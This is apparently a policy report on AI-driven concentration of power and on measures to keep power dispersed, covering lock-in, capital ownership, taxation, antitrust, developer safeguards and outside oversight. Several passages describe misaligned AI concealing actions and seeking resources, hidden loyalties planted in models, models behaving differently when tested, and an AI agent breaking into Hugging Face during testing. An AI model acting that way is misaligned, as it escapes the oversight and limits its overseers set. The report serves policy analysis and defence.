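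METR's investigation gave outsiders more information than ever before about an AI developer's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for speeding up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Readers have to trust METR, whose own team disagreed on some points, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

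The alternative is to trust the company, and that has worked less well. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Part of the problem was a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

McCandlish's worry has some theoretical support. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between AI developers in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) and found that developers can take more risks when they know more about one another's progress. Who gets the information therefore matters, because an auditor or a legislature can use it to restrain the leading developer, whereas a rival may use it to catch up.

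### Could the outcome become permanent?

Dictatorships have usually ended because the ruler died, his supporters deserted him, his subjects revolted or a foreign army invaded. The case for lock-in is that AI could make all of these much less likely. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI systems could store a set of goals and copy it without errors. An institution run by such systems could keep following its founder's instructions after his death and pursue the same goals for millions of years, as long as nobody outside it was strong enough to interfere.

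Resources in space might let a country turn a temporary lead in technology into a lasting economic one. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so nearly all of it is available only in space. Davidson supposes that a country reaches 90 percent of world output through a temporary lead in technology. The others would catch up once it ran out of things to invent. But if it claimed 90 percent of the solar system's resources while it was ahead, the others could copy all of its technology and still have only a tenth of the energy. Davidson describes his essay as speculative, and this is its most speculative part.

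MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that we can leave such problems for better AI to solve later, because some decisions will be made before that AI exists and will be hard to reverse. For example, countries have to agree to share power early, while each could still lose and may therefore be willing to sign. A country that has already won has little reason to share power.

History gives some reason to doubt lock-in. Venice's nobles held power for five centuries, until a foreign army removed them. A founder who wants to fix the rules permanently has to choose them before knowing what problems will arise, and may prefer to stay free to change them. If several people share power, they also have to agree on the rules. A government that couldn't adapt might also lose to one that could, unless it had no rivals left.

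But a regime can last a long time without dominating the world. North Korea's regime has survived since 1948 despite a very weak economy, partly because attacking it would be so dangerous. So a country with machine soldiers and nuclear weapons might remain a dictatorship indefinitely while its neighbours stayed free. That would be a catastrophe for its own people, but the rest of humanity could still shape its own future.

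### If the AI has its own goals

A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. Someone who uses such a system to seize power may lose that power to it, and preparing for a power grab makes this more likely. The plotters need AI that will break laws, conceal what it does and take control of networks or weapons. They also have to keep out auditors who might notice that it is misaligned. Cunningham and colleagues add that a sudden increase in capability would leave less time to develop safeguards.

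The system wouldn't have to be hostile. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that extra resources and freedom of action can help with many different tasks, so a system might seek them just to finish its work. They also stress that this doesn't mean every capable system would.

It is less clear whether many different AI systems would be safer than one. Suppose each system has a 10 percent chance of harmful goals that nobody detects. If a government runs everything on one system, it has a 10 percent chance of losing everything. If it uses ten systems whose faults are independent, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one is harmful, but almost no chance that all of them are. Ten systems are therefore safer if nine good ones can contain a bad one, but more dangerous if a single bad one can do irreparable damage. The faults may not be independent, because developers use similar methods and train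 models on one another's output.

Even if AI were reliably aligned, people could use it to seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse list this risk separately from takeover by AI. Someone plotting a takeover would much prefer a system that never betrayed him, so progress in making AI obedient could reduce the risk of AI takeover but increase the risk of human takeover, unless developers also made it refuse unlawful orders.

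### The case for some concentration

Spreading some AI capabilities widely would be a mistake, even if concentrating them is dangerous. The smallpox virus is a similar case. Only two laboratories officially keep it, one in the United States and one in Russia, and few people would feel safer if many more laboratories kept it.

Suppose that each holder of a dangerous AI capability has a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it, deliberately or accidentally. The chance that at least one does so within a year is about 0.5 percent with 5 holders and 63 percent with 1,000. In reality, the risk varies from person to person, and the few most willing to do harm matter more than the average, so the danger depends on whether those few have access.

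More developers can also make the race more dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, each team can move faster by neglecting safety, and extra teams can make a disaster more likely. A small group can more easily agree to slow down, and check that everyone keeps the agreement, than a large one. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call in September 2026 for AI developers to slow down, according to The Indian Express. A leader that is well ahead can also pause to test a model without losing its place.

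People who favour dispersal can reply that the smallpox comparison assumes trustworthy guardians. A developer might be able to use AI to take over its own government, which a laboratory can't do with a virus, and outsiders with much weaker AI might not notice or be able to respond. The calculation about 1,000 holders also leaves out what the other 999 can do, such as repairing software or developing a treatment for a new disease. And a small group that can easily agree on safety could just as easily agree to keep competitors out. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and chip production spread across democratic countries, and access to frontier AI for many parties.

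The most important evidence is how quickly defenders benefit from the same AI that attackers use. If companies with a new model repaired most serious flaws before criminals could exploit them, wide access would look much safer. The case for restriction would be stronger if AI helped untrained people make a pathogen in an ordinary laboratory, since a vaccine takes months to test and distribute. It would also help to know whether developers shorten their safety tests when a rival is close behind, and whether auditors and courts can stop a developer that is far ahead, because if they can't, concentrating the capability only replaces many small risks with one large one.

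When concentration becomes dangerous may depend on the capability. Almost everyone could have AI that finds faults in their own software, while only a few supervised laboratories have AI that designs viruses. Ownership of a model, control over its use and access to it can also be separated, so a country could restrict access to a dangerous model without letting one person decide how to use it.

### Conditions and warning signs

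| Condition | Evidence in late 2026 | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| A large lead | Open-weight models are about four months behind, and the largest developers have similar amounts of compute, but unreleased models hide part of any lead | One developer's internal models pull further ahead of every rival's from one test to the next |
| Research that accelerates itself | METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues put the feedback below the threshold, and Naam puts it far below | One more index point adds close to 15 percent to research productivity, or AI reliably completes week-long research projects without help |
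| A lead that lasts | Ideas still spread through products, publications and staff who change jobs | Developers stop selling their best models, AI replaces most of their researchers, or a government forbids sales to friendly countries |
| Power in the physical world | AI is much further along in software than in robotics | Factories build most of their own machines, or a few operators command thousands of armed drones |
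| Weak outside knowledge | METR got unusual access to Anthropic, but the public can't see most of its strongest evidence | Developers withdraw access from auditors, or use new models internally for many months without telling anyone |
| Power that nobody can reverse | No state relies mainly on machines to enforce its orders | The army, police and courts depend on one AI system, emergency powers have no end date, or one country claims most resources in space |
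| Misaligned AI in a position of power | Auditors have found hidden goals that researchers planted, but only when they could examine the model and its training data | A model behaves differently when it detects a test, or officials can no longer work without the system they are supposed to check |
| Dangerous capability in many hands | Developers have limited access to some new models, while others still publish theirs | Untrained people succeed at dangerous laboratory work with AI's help, or attackers exploit flaws faster than defenders repair them |

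## Which measures would keep power dispersed?

Governments, companies and voters could try to disperse power by spreading the ownership of capital or the income from it, giving more people access to capable AI, restricting what AI systems will do for their owners, or having outsiders watch the people in charge. Some of these measures would need most of the world's governments to agree, while a single company could adopt others.

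### Who would own the machines?

According to *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), proposals for sharing the income of a fully automated economy differ mainly in how much control they give people over the capital that produces it. The table follows the paper's order, from least control to most. The last column is this report's addition.

| Proposal | What people receive | Who controls the capital | How people could lose it |
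|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts | The rich owners | The owners stop giving |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | Private owners, whom the state can tax and regulate | Parliament cuts the payments |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or public services | The state, as a shareholder | The government spends or misuses the fund |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Citizens, as shareholders | They sell the shares |
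| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Shares, and a device that can stop some of the machines | Citizens, directly | The government takes or disables the devices |

A basic income could make everyone comfortable, but people would depend on a state that no longer needed their work. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already support many people who can't work. They also point out that honest rich taxpayers fund the courts that make other rich people pay their taxes. This arrangement can last a long time, but only if the rich keep enforcing it against one another.

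Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The dividend is very popular, yet the governor halved it in 2016 when oil revenue fell, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. Alaskans could still vote him out, but politicians could reduce any claim they had on the fund.

Giving people their own shares would avoid this problem, but people may not keep them. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold them cheaply or put them into investment funds that collapsed. Trammell and Ho mention limits on selling as a possible safeguard. Shares also give little control if they carry few votes. Even if every American owned some of Anthropic's ordinary shares, its founders would still control most of the votes.

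Trammell and Ho admit that kill switches sound cartoonish and that implementing them badly would be very dangerous. They include them because switching off a machine would work like a strike. One person's switch would hardly matter, but a million people acting together could stop a lot of production.

The state could also pay cash and let people buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why it might hand out capital instead: people may save too little, widespread ownership protects even those who own nothing, and a large fund may get better returns than small savers can. The second reason is the most relevant to political power, because when people sell their shares and ownership becomes more concentrated, most of the harm from any resulting oligarchy falls on others.

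### Taxing capital that can leave

In a fully automated economy, nearly all the money for these proposals would have to come from capital. Trammell and Patel recommend a tax on capital that rises steeply with wealth. They concede that it would slow growth more than a capital tax does today, because saving would drive growth. If capital earns 20 percent a year and its owners reinvest 80 percent of what they keep, the capital stock grows by 16 percent a year without a tax. With a 25 percent tax on capital income, it grows by 12 percent if people spend all the revenue, and after twenty years it is half as large as it would have been. A public fund that reinvested the revenue would avoid this loss, which is an argument for a fund over cash payments while growth is fast.

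Inheritance taxes would probably discourage saving less. According to research that Trammell and Patel cite, around half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing it has little effect on how much they save. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared out equally, wouldn't discourage saving at all, but the most persistent savers would still end up with nearly all the capital.

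A larger difficulty is that owners can shift their capital abroad without moving any machines, by making new investments elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. When one raises its tax, he reinvests all his income in the other. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the country with the lower tax has twice as much of his capital as the other after about eight years. If capital earns 100 percent, this takes seven months. Automated factories could also be built almost anywhere, because they wouldn't need skilled workers nearby.

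Evidence from existing wealth taxes is mixed. Marius Brülhart and colleagues found in *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (2022) that when a Swiss canton cut its wealth tax by one percentage point, reported wealth rose by at least 43 percent within six years. Only about a quarter of the increase came from people moving. Much of the rest seems to have been wealth that people had been able to hide because Swiss banks didn't report it to the tax office. Governments could tax wealth more effectively by requiring banks to report it. But the number of OECD countries with a wealth tax fell from twelve in 1990 to four in 2017.

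More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 percent on the profits of large multinational companies. But in January 2026, under pressure from the Trump administration, they exempted American companies, which include most frontier AI developers, from its main rules. Trammell and Patel expect coordination to become even harder, because a tax haven that attracted enough capital might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

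Land and minerals can't be moved abroad to escape a tax, but taxing them can't raise more than they earn, which is about 5 percent of income. Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations must, but the 5 percent required of foundations would hardly slow a fortune growing at 20 percent a year.

### Has large redistribution ever been peaceful?

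The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that large reductions in inequality have nearly always followed mass warfare, violent revolution, the collapse of a state or a deadly epidemic. In Japan, the richest 1 percent's share of income fell from about 20 percent in 1938 to about 6 percent in 1945, after years of wartime controls, inflation and bombing. Scheidel looked for peaceful reforms with comparable effects and found very few. If he is right, sharing the ownership of AI through legislation would have almost no precedent.

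Scheve and Stasavage agree that war mattered, but mainly because it changed people's sense of fairness. *Taxing the Rich*, which covers 20 countries over two centuries, finds that mass conscription was enough to produce heavy taxes on the rich, while neither the spread of the vote nor rising inequality was. An appeal to fairness might also work for AI, since developers trained their models on other people's writing and benefited from publicly funded research. But Scheve and Stasavage found few cases in which such an appeal led to heavy taxes without a mass war.

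Inequality has sometimes fallen peacefully. Sweden fought in neither world war, but the share of income going to its richest 1 percent fell from about a fifth early in the twentieth century to about a twentieth around 1980. Scheidel would answer that Sweden armed heavily and feared invasion. Brazil and most of its neighbours became less unequal in the 2000s through higher minimum wages, cash payments to poor families and better-paid work, although they remained very unequal. From 1903, the British government lent Irish tenant farmers money on easy terms to buy the land they farmed, and paid landlords a bonus for selling.

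In all these cases, poorer people had some leverage. Swedish workers had strong unions, Brazil's poor had votes that politicians wanted, and Irish tenants had spent decades withholding rent, sometimes with violence. Automation could weaken unions and perhaps the influence of votes, so peaceful redistribution is more likely before full automation than after it. The Irish case also suggests that owners resist less when the state pays them. A government could buy shares in AI companies now, but the price would already reflect investors' high hopes.

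### Access and competition

A government can build public data centres for universities, small companies and its own agencies, so that no AI company can cut off their access to computing. It can do this without anyone else's agreement, but it needs a lot of money. In 2023 an American task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on such a resource, about what Anthropic pays SpaceX for two months of computing. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 chips roughly comparable to the H100. Together they provide about 0.3 percent of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of that year. Data centres of this size are useful for research and for testing other developers' models, but they are far too small to train a model that could compete with those.

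Competition authorities can stop developers from merging. American guidelines presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of an already concentrated market. Combining Google DeepMind and Anthropic would add about 1,000 points, based on compute use among the five leading developers. But antitrust cases are slow. The American government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge didn't decide on remedies until September 2025, when he refused to make Google sell Chrome. Antitrust law also doesn't stop a company from getting ahead by building a better product. It could make AI less safe, because developers who agreed to slow down together might break the rules against cartels.

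Publishing a model's weights spreads capability faster than any public programme, and only the developer has to agree. But a developer can't take the weights back if the model turns out to help people make weapons. Forethought recommends different rules for different capabilities. Developers would share strategic advice widely, for example, but give cyber tools first to people who protect critical systems. AI that can do AI research would go to employees and auditors, so that an executive couldn't use it alone to make the next model secretly loyal to them. Military AI would stay restricted, and several government bodies would oversee it.

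Vincent and colleagues propose that the people who produce information should bargain with AI developers as a group. A single journalist has no leverage over a developer, because her articles are easy to copy and the developer can train a model without them. An organisation that represented most journalists could demand payment, or restrict what developers may do with models trained on the articles. Governments would first have to make clear that such organisations don't break antitrust law. The proposal is largely untested, and its success would depend on courts. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for using pirated copies of their books, but the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books needed no permission.

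Armies and governments can buy AI from several developers, so that one company can't build a hidden loyalty into every system and the systems can be used to check one another. This costs more and makes the systems harder to connect. In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Having several suppliers protects a country better from a disloyal company than from a disloyal president, because the government can turn to other suppliers if one sets limits, as the Department could when Anthropic insisted on its two restrictions. Forethought therefore adds a rule that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

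### Rules for the models and the people who run them

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules on whether their models may help people gain power. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Claude must refuse to help anyone gain power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself", and nothing can justify helping with the most extreme seizures of power. In the late 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for "eroding participation in civic processes". Customers can't override the highest rules in the Model Spec.

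Each company wrote its own rules and can change them. Publishing the rules still helps, because employees, customers and journalists can notice if a company removes one. But they can't tell from the published text whether a model follows the rules. Forethought asks developers to have several independent groups test their models and to publish the results. Strict rules can also block legitimate work, because a model that refuses to do legal research for a plotter may also refuse to do it for a campaign manager.

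These rules are of little use if an executive can get a version of the model without them. Forethought recommends several limits that would apply to senior executives as well as junior staff:

- Different teams control different stages of training, and at least two people review every change to the code.
- Using a model without its usual restrictions requires several people's permission, and the system records what they do with it.
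- After training, the developer computes a short code from the model's weights and stores it in several places. If anyone alters the weights, the code no longer matches.
- AI systems alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup.

The code shows only that nobody has changed the model since training. It can't reveal a loyalty added during training, so Forethought would ideally have auditors see the training code as well as the model's internals and data. Security measures also slow researchers down. Researchers routinely adjust their models, and any adjustment could remove a safeguard, but requiring approval for each one would slow their work considerably. Forethought says this problem needs more research.

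A rule can bind staff but not their leader. Launching a nuclear missile from an American silo takes at least two crew members, but the president can order the launch alone. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by requiring two engineers to approve every change while letting the chief executive approve exceptions.

### Oversight from outside

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control they agreed to: monitoring of the models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and a committee of independent directors. The accord adds no legal requirements. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, so each company can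 choose its own. The dangers it mentions include hacking and biological weapons, but a company could comply with the accord without checking whether its chief executive was misusing a model.

The companies have since promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). It was therefore too soon in early December to judge the audits.

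Evaluators who work inside a company for months can see more than auditors who read only what the company sends them. METR's investigation at Anthropic is the best example so far, despite the redactions. Only the developer has to agree to such an arrangement, which makes it easy to start but also easy to end.

Laws are harder to escape, and the status of the main ones varied in December 2026.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
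|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The European Commission can demand information, test models, order a developer to withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue | The Commission has had these powers since August 2026 |
| State laws on frontier AI | Illinois requires audits, and California protects some employees who report catastrophic risks | Passed, but Congress could override them |
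| FRONTIER Act | Audits and incident reports, with emergency powers for the commerce secretary | Introduced in the House, where one of its two authors is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to shut their systems down, and the Homeland Security Department could order them to | In a House committee |

The European rules exempt AI used only for military or national security purposes, which is the kind a coup would most likely need. The American bills have gaps too. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the AI Kill Switch Act applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and only to incidents outside structured tests. In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lieu introduced his bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but the bill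 might not have covered it, because the agent used an unreleased model and the break-in began during a test. An executive who kept a model for himself could benefit from the same gap. Still, defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, about a fifth of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the first half of 2026.

Congress also has to decide what happens to state laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding their own requirements for audits and incident reports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, now wants to override only weaker state laws, but her Republican co-author hasn't agreed. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a debate where an industry representative argued that differing state laws are hardest on small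 companies. If so, these laws could increase concentration. But they also prevent a federal government friendly to one developer from removing all of that developer's obligations at once.

Whistleblowers can reveal what auditors miss, at little cost to the public. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists federal whistleblower protection among the proposals for 2027. This protection would become less useful as developers automated their research, because fewer people would be there to notice problems. That is a reason to keep some employees involved in training models even when AI could do their jobs.

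Limits on political money would be the hardest to introduce in the United States. The Supreme Court has held since 1976 that capping campaign spending violates freedom of speech, so a cap would require either a Court willing to overturn that ruling or a constitutional amendment ratified by 38 states. Maine voters approved a narrower rule in 2024, a limit on donations to super PACs, but a federal judge blocked it the next year. Congress could more easily require groups such as Public First Action to name their donors. Neither change would do much to limit lobbying, which seems to give companies better value than spending on elections.

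### One project or several?

Some Americans want the government to combine frontier AI development in a single national project. Forethought accepts that this could end the race between companies, pay for more safety research and make it harder for foreign spies to steal a model. But the army and the government would then depend on one supplier. Outsiders could hardly check it for hidden loyalties, and it would have no competitors to make it share its best systems. Forethought thinks the danger of coups is a reason not to centralise, but doesn't claim that it is decisive.

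Forethought suggests the Manhattan Project as a model of sharing control with an ally. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic bombs against anyone without each other's consent. Britain gave its consent in July 1945. A year later, Congress passed a law that ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain. The agreement was a weak safeguard because leaders had kept it secret, and most members of Congress couldn't defend a promise they didn't know existed.

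If a country did create a single project, Forethought would want courts, legislators and allies to oversee it, and several companies to sell access to its models.

### Who restrains the state?

Oversight of developers also gives power to the overseers. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A Senate draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). These powers could stop a reckless company, but a president could also use them against a company that refused to help him watch his opponents. The Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic gives a practical reason to worry about such misuse.

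Officials also learn things that the public doesn't. An order Trump signed in June 2026 asks developers for access to advanced models a month before release (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). In August, the White House refused to publish its framework for evaluating models (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Keeping the framework secret can stop developers from preparing for the evaluation, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing whether the government treats all developers alike.

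Legislators could reduce this danger without giving up the powers. They could make emergency orders expire after a few weeks unless a court extends them, and require the government to explain each order to members of both parties. Forethought similarly wants developers to share information about their models with legislators from all major parties, as well as with officials and independent auditors. The main drawback is that more people would then be able to leak the information.

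### Rules that need the consent of those they restrain

The people with the most to lose from these measures often have to approve them. Developers choose their own auditors under the accord, and Trump, who has encouraged the industry to police itself, could veto the bills in Congress. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports growing support for regulation in both parties, but no agreement on what a law should contain. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. If every member voted, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

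Forethought argues that powerful people may support limits on their own power because they don't yet know which of them would win a struggle for control. A chief executive may want a rule against hidden loyalties in AI systems because a competitor could otherwise plant one, and a president may want the same rule because he buys from both companies. The argument is strongest while several developers are close together, and weaker for anyone far enough ahead to expect to win.

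Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards while seizing power. A leader could quickly dismiss an internal safety team. Removing a court-appointed auditor, or a contract condition that the other side can enforce, would take longer and would warn other people while they still had time to respond.
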